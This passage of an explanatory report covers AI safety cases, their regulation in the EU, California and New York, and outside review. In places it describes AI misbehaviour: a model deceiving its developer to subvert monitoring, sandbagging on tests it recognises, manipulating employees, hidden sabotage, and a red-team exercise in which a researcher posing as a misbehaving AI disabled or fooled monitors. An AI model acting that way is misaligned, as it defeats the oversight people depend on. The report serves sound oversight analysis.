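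The regulator can still come under pressure to choose an attacker that the industry considers it feasible to stop. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised the threat that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. Its staff changed some of their recommendations after the industry objected, for instance to including certain weapons. Officials said the changes were due to further analysis of intelligence. The US Government Accountability Office nevertheless found in 2006 that the process had created the appearance that the NRC based the changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against.

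The NRC then tests the defences with mock attacks. According to its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors visit each plant every three years and, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, design scenarios to exploit possible weaknesses. The attackers try to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment that its actual loss would damage the reactor's core or spent fuel. A second team defends against the mock attack while the plant's normal guards stay on duty.

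In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises at power plants and a fuel facility. It rated the defence effective in 30, marginal in one and ineffective in two. If these were a random sample, the true rate of ineffective defence could be from about 1 to 20 per cent. The NRC classed every ineffective exercise since 2018 as a finding of very low security significance. That seems generous for a failed defence, although plants must add extra protection where needed while they fix the weakness.

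Earlier results were much worse. Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that mock attackers succeeded at 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998, even though the owners had strengthened security beforehand. The plants all had security programmes, so the exercises exposed weaknesses that their own preparations had missed. The industry pressed the NRC to end the tests, and the NRC briefly did, but Congress made them a legal requirement in 2005. Lyman, a long-standing critic of the NRC, says that security has improved significantly and that about 5 to 10 per cent of plants now fail each year.

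The NRC is now giving up part of this role. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), a memo of 2 April, records the commission's decision to stop running its own exercises after the current three-year cycle and instead observe a single exercise run by each plant. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* says that the wider changes to security inspections keep their basic goals at about half the previous cost. Lyman argues that a plant testing itself has too many opportunities to bias the exercise in its own favour. The same objection applies to a jailbreak bounty when the developer chooses the questions, judges the answers and decides what to publish.

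Staged attacks transfer to AI quite directly, and government testers already do something similar when they search for jailbreaks. But a good result is less reassuring for a model than for a nuclear plant. A plant's defence that fails in 2 out of 33 exercises may be acceptable, because real attacks are rare and attackers probably get only one chance. Someone attacking a model can try repeatedly in private.

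### Safety cases that confirm what people already believe

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod's safety case had taken nearly four years to prepare and cost more than £400,000, according to the official review, as reported in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books).

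The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led that review, published in 2009. It called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. The people involved generally assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork to complete, and it missed the fire risk.

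Haddon-Cave thought the problem went beyond one aircraft, and *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) lists the faults of the military's safety cases. They were long and obscure, the armed forces routinely paid contractors to write them, and the people who operated the equipment had too little say. Auditors checked only whether the writers had followed the process. His review recommended calling them "Risk Cases" instead, to focus writers on what could go wrong.

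The usual reply is that the practice was at fault, not the method. The review supports this, because it concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill and care would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Cullen also thought that people had misunderstood the purpose of safety cases. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that, in a later inquiry into a rail crash, he wrote that they were meant to be "an aid to thinking about risk, not an end in themselves".

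The reply is convincing about the Nimrod, but it doesn't fully answer the general criticism. The analyses of the fuel depots had similar weaknesses across many companies, so one careless team cannot be the whole explanation. Any organisation that needs a safety case before it can operate has a reason to reach a favourable conclusion. An AI developer with a release date has the same reason, and the wording of Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 shows how easily the expected answer can influence the evidence.

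Some remedies are straightforward. The people writing a safety case can start with the ways the model could cause harm and look for evidence that each could happen before they argue that it won't. They can involve the engineers who run the safeguards and the investigators who handle misuse, who are likely to know where practice differs from the written procedures. A reviewer can ask which hazards they discovered while writing the safety case, and what the developer changed as a result. If there were no discoveries or changes, the writers may only have confirmed what they already believed.

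## Meeting the law when a capability cannot be excluded

California legislators tried to write the inability argument into law with SB 1047, a bill that Senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and others likely to perform as well. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* describes an early version, in which a developer could make a "positive safety determination" about a model only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. The developer had to allow for a safety margin and for changes people might make after training.

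The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* would have required a developer to decide, before training a model, whether it could exclude a dangerous capability. The developer would have had to extrapolate from earlier models, and if those had already saturated the tests, it could not have excluded the capability. It could still have trained the model, but under heavier duties, such as being able to shut the model down completely.

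In a later draft, the California Legislature replaced "reasonably exclude the possibility" with "provide reasonable assurance". That lowered the certainty required, but the developer still had to show that the capability was absent. The final bill dropped that requirement and prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer could have met that standard with evidence about its safeguards. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and the state bills that followed focused more on transparency and less on liability (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

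### The European Union

The EU's AI Act doesn't require a developer to exclude a capability either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, lists four duties the Act places on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk: evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission's AI Office can designate smaller ones.

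The Act says little about how to meet these duties. Companies can sign a voluntary code, whose safety chapter comes from Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. The chapter requires something close to a safety case:

1. The developer sets acceptance criteria for each systemic risk, normally as tiers of capability.
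2. It applies them with a safety margin, which allows for improvements after testing, for tests that fail to draw out what the model can do, and for safeguards that attackers may get around.
3. It adds mitigations, such as refusal training, filters or staged access. These have to withstand adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks and further training.
4. It goes ahead only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it has to strengthen the mitigations, or restrict, withhold or withdraw the model.
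5. It sends the AI Office a model report that justifies the decision.

A developer with saturated tests can follow these steps by placing its model in the higher tier and basing its safety argument on its mitigations. The safety margin makes it hard to argue for the lower tier when a test result is close to the threshold. For example, the result of Anthropic's planning trial for Claude Opus 4 was too close to its threshold to leave any reasonable margin.

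The model report must explain why the risk is acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The second requirement is especially useful for a safeguards argument, which can fail suddenly. But the Code lets developers choose their own acceptance criteria and sets no maximum probability of catastrophe, so it has the same gap as companies' voluntary policies. The public also sees less than the regulator. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu explains that signatories publish only high-level summaries, and only where these are needed to reduce risk. They must keep detailed records for at least ten years. Developers starting from nothing can use METR's (2025) free template, which is based mainly on the safety chapter.

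Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* exempts them only if they can't find a qualified evaluator or if the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the second exemption with a company that trains three sizes of model at once. If the company can justify the safety of the largest model and applies similar mitigations to the other two, it doesn't have to repeat all the work for them.

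The exemption is sensible for a smaller model in the same family, but saturation makes it easier to abuse. Similarity depends partly on benchmark scores, and two models near the top of a saturated benchmark can differ greatly. In the invented banknote example, a later model might match its predecessor's score on the printing exam and still be the first that can help a novice whose press keeps smearing. The Code also requires that the developer know of no other difference likely to raise the risk, and a reviewer should concentrate on that condition.

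Open-weight models get little special treatment. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that the exemption for open-source models doesn't cover those with systemic risk. Since mitigations have to withstand further training, the developer of an open-weight model can rely little on its refusals to show that it is safe. The Code makes one concession based on marginal risk, which is that a developer need not meet its security commitment for a model less capable than one anyone can already download, because a thief would gain nothing by stealing it.

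### What Brussels can do since August 2026

The duties on model developers took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model, require changes and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed some rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028, but the rules for advanced models went ahead, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

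These powers are strong, but the evaluation unit had only 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit also depends on what companies tell it. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post.

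### California and New York

California's SB 53 replaced the vetoed bill and took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the state later amended it to resemble California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

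The higher compute limit excludes many models that the EU covers. CSIS cites estimates from May 2026 that put only three notable models above 10²⁶ operations and about fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These figures suggest that the EU's rules cover about six times as many models as the higher limit does, though such estimates can miss models whose makers keep their training compute secret.

California defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying property worth over $1 billion. Law Commentary's *California Enacts AI Safety Disclosure Law Targeting “Frontier” Model Developers* lists the qualifying causes, which include expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, major cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and loss of control. New York uses nearly the same definition.

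Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53* explains that the definition excludes information people can already get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer arguing that its model adds negligible marginal risk can therefore point to a textbook, but not to a rival's chatbot. The exclusion also covers only information, and a model that carries out an attack, or corrects a novice's mistakes over several weeks, does more than repeat what a textbook contains.

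A large developer in California must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets capability thresholds, assesses its mitigations and decides whether to deploy a model. Before each release, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the report can be part of a system card. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* reports that large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

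Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In New York they have 72 hours, with the same 24-hour limit for emergencies. Mayer Brown (2025) lists the four kinds of incident that count in California:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
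- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring outside an evaluation, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Most of these reporting requirements apply only if somebody has been hurt. Anthropic would not have had to report that contractor traffic ran without biology classifiers for eleven months, because it found no resulting harm. Reports to the Office of Emergency Services are also exempt from public-records requests, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), so outsiders see only an anonymised annual summary.

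California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. In New York, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Neither state requires an outside audit. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year from 2030, but only to check whether the company had followed its own protocol. Illinois went further in 2026 with SB 315, which requires independent audits of large developers, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

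### Whether a developer may release the model anyway

None of these laws forbids releasing a model just because nobody has determined whether it has a dangerous capability. California and New York require disclosure, and they hold a developer to what it has published. New York's legislature originally voted to prohibit any deployment that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law contains no such ban.

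The EU comes closer to a ban. A developer that signs the Code promises not to release a model whose risk it considers unacceptable, and the Commission can take the model off the market if it disagrees with the developer's judgment. But the developer decides first and, unlike the operator of a North Sea oil platform, doesn't need approval beforehand.

Under California law, a company that promises in its framework not to release a model above some threshold without certain safeguards commits a violation if it releases one without them. The company can change the framework, provided it publishes the new version and explains the change. Legal enforcement makes voluntary promises more reliable, but it also gives a company's lawyers a reason to recommend vague ones.

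AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. SB 1047's determination supports that view, since test saturation would have made it unusable within about a year of the veto. But a company can fully comply with disclosure rules while publishing a poor safety argument, so publication helps only if someone reads the argument and can act on it.

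The laws also differ in who has to prove what. Under SB 1047's early draft, a developer that wanted to avoid the heavier duties had to show that a capability was absent. Under the EU Code, the developer has to justify its decision, but the Commission can fine it only after finding that it broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The Commission can demand new mitigations based on its own evaluation only if that evaluation raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Saturated tests may not meet that standard, because they don't show that the model is dangerous. In California, the attorney general has to prove that the developer failed to publish or report, breached its framework or made a misleading statement, without the state having to show that the model is dangerous or the developer having to show that it is safe.

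SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer therefore takes a legal risk if it writes "our model cannot help a novice make a weapon" on the basis of saturated tests. Writing "our tests no longer rule this out, and we rely on the following safeguards" is safer and more accurate.

### One model under three laws

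Suppose a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion decides on 1 October 2026 to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. The model saturates its biology tests, and no uplift trial has settled whether it could help a novice. The company has signed the EU Code. It plans to release the model on 1 March 2027 through its own servers, with classifiers, account bans and a bounty for jailbreaks.

| | European Union | California | New York |
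|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Notify the Commission by 15 October 2026, then give the AI Office the safety framework | Publish the framework and send regular summaries of risk from internal use | Publish the framework |
| At release | Model report by 1 March, or an interim report then and the full one by 22 March | Transparency report by 1 March | Similar report by 1 March |
| After a serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours, or 24 hours in an emergency |
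| Who can take action | The Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | €60 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

The company can base all of these documents on one safety case. In it, the company should state that the tests no longer exclude the capability, describe the attackers its safeguards are meant to stop, and report how long outside testers searched for jailbreaks and what they found. For the EU, it should add its safety margin and the conditions that would invalidate the argument, such as a universal jailbreak that stays public for more than a week. It will also need an independent evaluator, since it can't easily claim that the new model is similarly safe to an earlier one when the benchmarks no longer separate the two.

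Many people can object to a release, but an objection alone cannot halt it. In the EU, anyone can complain to the AI Office, companies that build on the model have their own channel, and people who work with the developer can report it to the office confidentially. In California, members of the public can report an incident, and the law protects employees who warn the authorities about a catastrophic risk. New York's legislators removed similar protection from their bill, which CSIS considers a missed opportunity. The removal matters here because staff are often the only people who know that a safeguard isn't running.

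Now suppose that on 5 April someone publishes a universal jailbreak, and nobody is known to have used it to cause harm. The company's main argument has failed, but neither state's law requires an incident report. The EU Code does require the company to update its model report, because it has reason to believe that its justification no longer holds. For a developer that relies on safeguards, the most useful difference between the regimes is that the EU rules require action when the safety case fails, whereas the American ones mostly require it only after an injury.

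If the company published the weights instead, it would file much the same documents but could no longer rely on its safeguards argument. In the EU, it would need another reason to call the risk acceptable. In California, it could disclose that it had no effective safeguards against misuse and release the model anyway, unless its own framework prohibited this. An EU order could stop the company from offering the model but would not affect copies already downloaded.

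### Proposals for stronger rules

The US has no federal law of this kind, so the government has relied mainly on voluntary agreements. In an executive order of 2 June, President Trump asked developers for about a month of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order's review framework was not public in September, when a coalition letter from ARI (2026) urged Trump to publish it. A developer can't design a safety case to meet criteria it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell what passing the review means.

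On 29 September, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the board. These layers would help with the coverage failures that internal teams have missed. The accord creates no new legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding.

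The government has nevertheless stopped a release without any AI safety law. In June it used an export control directive to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's strongest models. Such a directive can come within days and doesn't depend on whether the developer's safety case is sound.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants Congress to go further. He proposes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and government powers over the pace of development. These powers would include blocking risky training and requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. For a developer with saturated tests, the embedded evaluators could matter most, because they would have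 access like an employee's and could check whether the safeguards run where the developer says they do in its safety case.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that a leading company wants rules its competitors can't afford to follow. Sacks had already attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that would treat models above 10²⁵ operations as frontier models. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

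Critics who favour regulation also distrust the source. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic is currently winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

Amodei replies that responsible practices spread when a leading company adopts them first, and that Anthropic has already begun following parts of the plan voluntarily. For example, it has started working with embedded evaluators. The rules would also restrict Anthropic's fastest-moving research. This fairly answers the claim that the plan places no burden on Anthropic, but it doesn't address Sacks's point about smaller companies. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, or $14 million at an assumed price of $2 an hour. Many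 startups could afford that. A revenue floor like California's $500 million would exempt most of them, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The compact does not yet require developers to file anything, and Burnham has indicated that a dedicated British AI law should wait until countries agree on principles.

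Two drafts in Congress could change the American rules more directly, though neither had become law by early December. A June draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would also override them, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Terry's *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (2026) reports that Amodei's own proposals met with little enthusiasm outside Anthropic.

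If Congress creates a power to block models, it will have to decide who bears the burden of proof. When biology tests are saturated and no trial has settled the question, no one can prove that a model is dangerous or that it lacks the capability. The government could therefore rarely block such a model if it had to prove danger, and the developer could rarely release one if it had to prove that the capability was absent, as in the first drafts of SB 1047. A requirement to show that the remaining risk is acceptable would let the decision depend on the safeguards.

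## Combining the arguments and deciding when the case expires

One argument is rarely enough to show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Attackers sometimes get past safeguards, access restrictions have gaps, and a clean record proves little about rare disasters. Developers therefore combine several arguments, which helps only to the extent that the arguments would not all fail for the same reason.

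### Two legs and a shared assumption

In 2003, the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and Bev Littlewood studied such combinations, which they called multi-legged arguments. Each leg is a line of reasoning that would support the claim on its own, so the claim loses its support only if every leg fails.

A safety case might use two arguments to support the claim that nobody will make a biological weapon with a model's help. The first is that safeguards keep attackers from getting enough answers. The second is that attackers who do get the answers lack the manual skill to use them. Suppose a reviewer thinks each argument has a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If the two chances are independent, the chance that both arguments are unsound is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent.

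But both legs assume that the attackers are novices. A trained microbiologist already has the manual skill and may need only a few answers, which even good safeguards occasionally let through. If this shared assumption accounts for five of the ten points of doubt about each leg, then:

joint doubt = 0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05 / 0.95)² = 5.3 per cent

The first term is the chance that the shared assumption is wrong, and the second is the chance that the assumption is right but both legs fail for separate reasons. The calculation resembles the one for physical safety layers that fail from a common cause.

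| Version of the example | Joint doubt |
|---|---|
| Two independent legs | 1.0% |
| Two legs that share five points of doubt | 5.3% |
| Three legs that share five points of doubt | 5.0% |
| Two legs, with the shared doubt cut to 2.5 points | 2.8% |

Better evidence about who the attackers are is therefore much more useful than a third argument that also assumes they are novices. The percentages are only judgements, but a reviewer who writes them down has to consider what the arguments have in common.

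Google DeepMind's inability case on scheming contained two arguments, that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked stealth and that it lacked awareness of its situation, and either would have been enough. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, raise the serious objection that both arguments rely on testing with proxy tasks. A model that recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed could undermine both.

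Two arguments count as legs of a safety case only if each would be enough on its own. Many parts of a safety case are instead steps that must all hold, so the doubts about them accumulate. For example, classifiers must be strong and must also cover all the traffic. If the doubts are independent, 10 per cent doubt about each condition leaves 19 per cent doubt that both hold.

The same applies to separate routes to harm. If the joint doubt is 5.3 per cent for misuse through the product and 10 per cent for theft of the weights, the chance that at least one route is open is about 15 per cent. Even a perfect argument about misuse would reduce that only to 10 per cent.

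A short record without observed misuse usually can't serve as a leg for rare catastrophes, because it barely changes the estimated risk.

### Listing defeaters

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would invalidate a step of a safety case. In their August 2026 paper, Barrett and colleagues show how to keep a list of defeaters, using the example of an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants a coding agent built on Gemini 2.5 to write some of the robots' software.

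The team first tried to reuse DeepMind's inability case, but DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. The case also concerned harm that reviewers took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. So the team built a larger case and kept the inability argument as extra support in one branch. In other branches, the team argued that RobotCorp would catch harmful code, or limit the damage if some got through, and in another that the agent could not corrupt the evidence in the case.

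The list has 18 defeaters. For each one, the team recorded the step it attacks, its status and its severity. Eleven concern the inability branch, four concern oversight and three concern the case as a whole. The team had resolved none of them, though it had replaced the assumption that one of them attacked.

Barrett and colleagues judge that many of these defeaters would defeat an inability argument on its own but matter less here, because the case relies on other safeguards. For example, the model might recognise tests and change its behaviour, which they rate as a severe problem for the inability branch but irrelevant to the oversight branches.

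This reasoning is sound, but the lower ratings are provisional because the team had not yet gathered evidence for the new branches. A developer should downgrade a defeater only when the argument that makes it less important has its own evidence. The team also left open a severe defeater, which is that four properties it claimed were jointly sufficient might share a failure mode.

The same approach works for misuse, as in this invented list for a case that combines safeguards, vetting and attackers' lack of manual skill.

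| Defeater | Effect on one argument | Effect on the combined case |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes the rule-out tests | Fatal to an inability argument | None, if no other step assumes inability |
| Someone publishes a universal jailbreak | Fatal to the safeguards argument until repaired | Serious, but vetting and lack of skill may still stop most attackers |
| One vendor's traffic skips the classifiers | Serious for the safeguards argument | Worse if the same vendor also does the vetting |
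| The attackers include trained biologists | Removes the argument from lack of skill | Possibly fatal, because the other arguments also assumed novices |

The people who wrote a case struggle to find its defeaters, as the Nimrod review showed. Barrett and colleagues had some success by comparing their case with guidance from another field, British advice on human insiders. They noticed that they hadn't considered an AI that manipulates employees or helps a malicious employee get access to systems. They also recommend asking whether the argument is coherent only because someone left out awkward facts or drew the system's boundary too narrowly. Anthropic's February report would have failed that check because it left out the contractor platforms.

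Barrett and colleagues also worry that AI-written documents can look coherent even when nobody understands them. They want the person who approves a release to record which parts of the case they can explain themselves and which they take on trust, and why. The approver would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The team has designed tests of this understanding, such as defending the case without AI help, but has not tried them on anyone.

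### Conditions that end the case

A safety case applies to a particular model, with particular safeguards, against particular attackers. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that the conclusions of its pilot report on sabotage by its models also covered future models within a specified scope. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed 13 claims that its argument about misalignment relied on, with examples of what would put each in doubt. This section condenses five of them.

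| What the argument relies on | What would put it in doubt |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has audited every widely used model | Broad use of a newly fine-tuned model, apart from small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute |
| The audit methods still work | A gain in reasoning ability equal to at least three months of progress at the early-2025 pace |
| People can see what the model does | A risky use in which fewer than 25 technical staff have any meaningful view of its behaviour |
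| Safeguards outside the model still work | A score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out hidden sabotage |
| Progress is gradual | Five times as much reinforcement learning, or a gain equal to a fivefold increase in training compute |

If one of these conditions is met, Anthropic can't reuse the old argument without further investigation, though this doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Some conditions are easy to check because they use numbers, but others depend on words such as "major" and "dramatic".

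A safety case can expire quickly. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), the February report's section on automated research covered only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview two months later.

A misuse case needs different conditions. The following are suggestions, and the right limits depend on how long an attack takes.

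| Event | Why the case no longer holds | What would renew it |
|---|---|---|
| A new universal jailbreak | The safeguards no longer delay attackers | Repair it well within the time an attack needs, then repeat the search that found it. For hacking, suspend the affected access at once |
| A coverage gap | The test results don't apply to the unprotected traffic | Close the gap, search the stored traffic and look for similar gaps |
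| A changed threat model, for example if one session turns out to be enough | The safeguards were designed for different attackers | Estimate the risk again for the new attackers |
| A stronger model, or tools that make the old one stronger | The model may give more uplift than anyone measured | Measure uplift again and retest the safeguards |
| A changed safeguard, such as a narrower classifier margin | Testers examined a different version | Repeat the tests that the change could affect |
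| Three months since the last review | Some of these events may have gone unnoticed | Check every condition, including the traffic counts |

The last row matters because a developer can respond only to events it notices. If events that invalidate the case happen twice a year on average and the developer notices half of them, the chance that it is unknowingly relying on an invalid case is 22 per cent after three months and 63 per cent after a year. With quarterly reviews, the developer would probably have found the contractor gap within three months instead of eleven, provided somebody compared the traffic counts.

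RobotCorp's case also lasts three months, and the company has to revalidate it sooner if the model changes. Revalidating after a change is harder for a business that rents its model. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that a supplier may update the model without telling its customers. They propose a registry of validated safety cases so that overseers can trace what changed between versions.

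The developer should also decide in advance what happens if the case expires before anyone renews it, such as moving users to an older model or limiting access to vetted customers. Otherwise the model will stay in use while the review runs late.

### What outside reviewers can see and publish

METR's work with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much the terms of outside review can vary.

| Engagement | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over publication | What Anthropic removed |
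|---|---|---|---|
| Automated research, review published in May | The report and some unpublished evidence | Veto | Nothing |
| Misalignment, review published in October | The internal report only | Veto and redaction | Nothing |
| Research acceleration, assessment published in November | Extensive internal data | Redaction, which METR could disclose | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |
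| Embedded team, announced in October | Nearly everything Anthropic's own risk team can use | No veto | Not yet known |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but that review drew on a single document. Jurkovic and colleagues call the review relatively lightweight, and they changed only minor wording and some methodology after Anthropic's comments. METR saw far more material in November, but the public could check much less of it. A lack of redactions is therefore a poor measure of openness unless readers also know what the reviewer saw.

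METR reduced this problem in November by publishing a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. It was also free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, similarly states that the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where METR notes otherwise. These disclosures show readers where they still have to trust METR's judgement.

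Access to systems can reveal problems that no document would. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an exercise in which a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. METR still concluded that current models would find this very hard, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. This conclusion holds only while models plan in text that monitors can read, so it should have its own expiry condition.

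春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that the embedded team has six people, with company hardware and desks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

A month before the announcement, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not do this job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. He also considers it too small, and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

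Both of METR's reviews on automated research challenged Anthropic's account. A reviewer that served the company's interests would have been unlikely to publish either, so the reviews partly address the concern about METR's independence.

The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic still chooses which outside reviewers to admit. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute for testing. Only a law could give reviewers access that the company can't withdraw.

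### Whether companies will make high-assurance cases

A high-assurance case would show with great confidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Early in 2025 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that AI companies were unlikely to make such cases if very powerful AI arrived within a few years. The methods barely exist, and developing them would take longer than a company racing its competitors thinks it has. A company that tried and failed would also have to stop while the others carried on.

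Even a small chance that the argument is wrong makes the standard hard to meet. Suppose a developer concludes that the yearly chance of catastrophe is one in 10,000, but there is a 5.3 per cent chance that its reasoning is unsound and the true figure is one in 100. The overall chance is then about six in 10,000, and most of it comes from the possibility that the reasoning is unsound. The developer would have to be about 99 per cent sure of its reasoning just to keep this doubt from doubling the claimed risk. RobotCorp's case uses the same figure, one in 10,000, as its target, and the team's list of defeaters includes the fact that nobody derived that number.

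*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more basic obstacle when the risk is that people lose control of AI. Companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and no company publishes a set of claims that covers all the important questions. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, therefore wants companies and outside investigators to publish much more evidence before anyone tries to audit safety cases. Outside scientists could then form their own views and judge the quality of the evaluators' work.

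One reply to Greenblatt is that trying to write a safety case can be useful even if the attempt falls short. Barrett and colleagues could not justify using Gemini throughout RobotCorp, so they limited the proposal to a coding agent. When they couldn't justify that either, they considered instead whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence. The attempt was useful because it prevented a deployment that nobody could defend. But this was a role-playing exercise, so no real company lost sales by waiting.

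Another reply is that competition is a reason for regulation. North Sea platform operators all have to write safety cases, so none is at a disadvantage to a competitor that skips the work. A similar legal duty for AI developers would answer the objection about racing, but it would not create the missing methods. A regulator that demanded high assurance today would have to refuse nearly every frontier model or accept documents that only appear to provide it.

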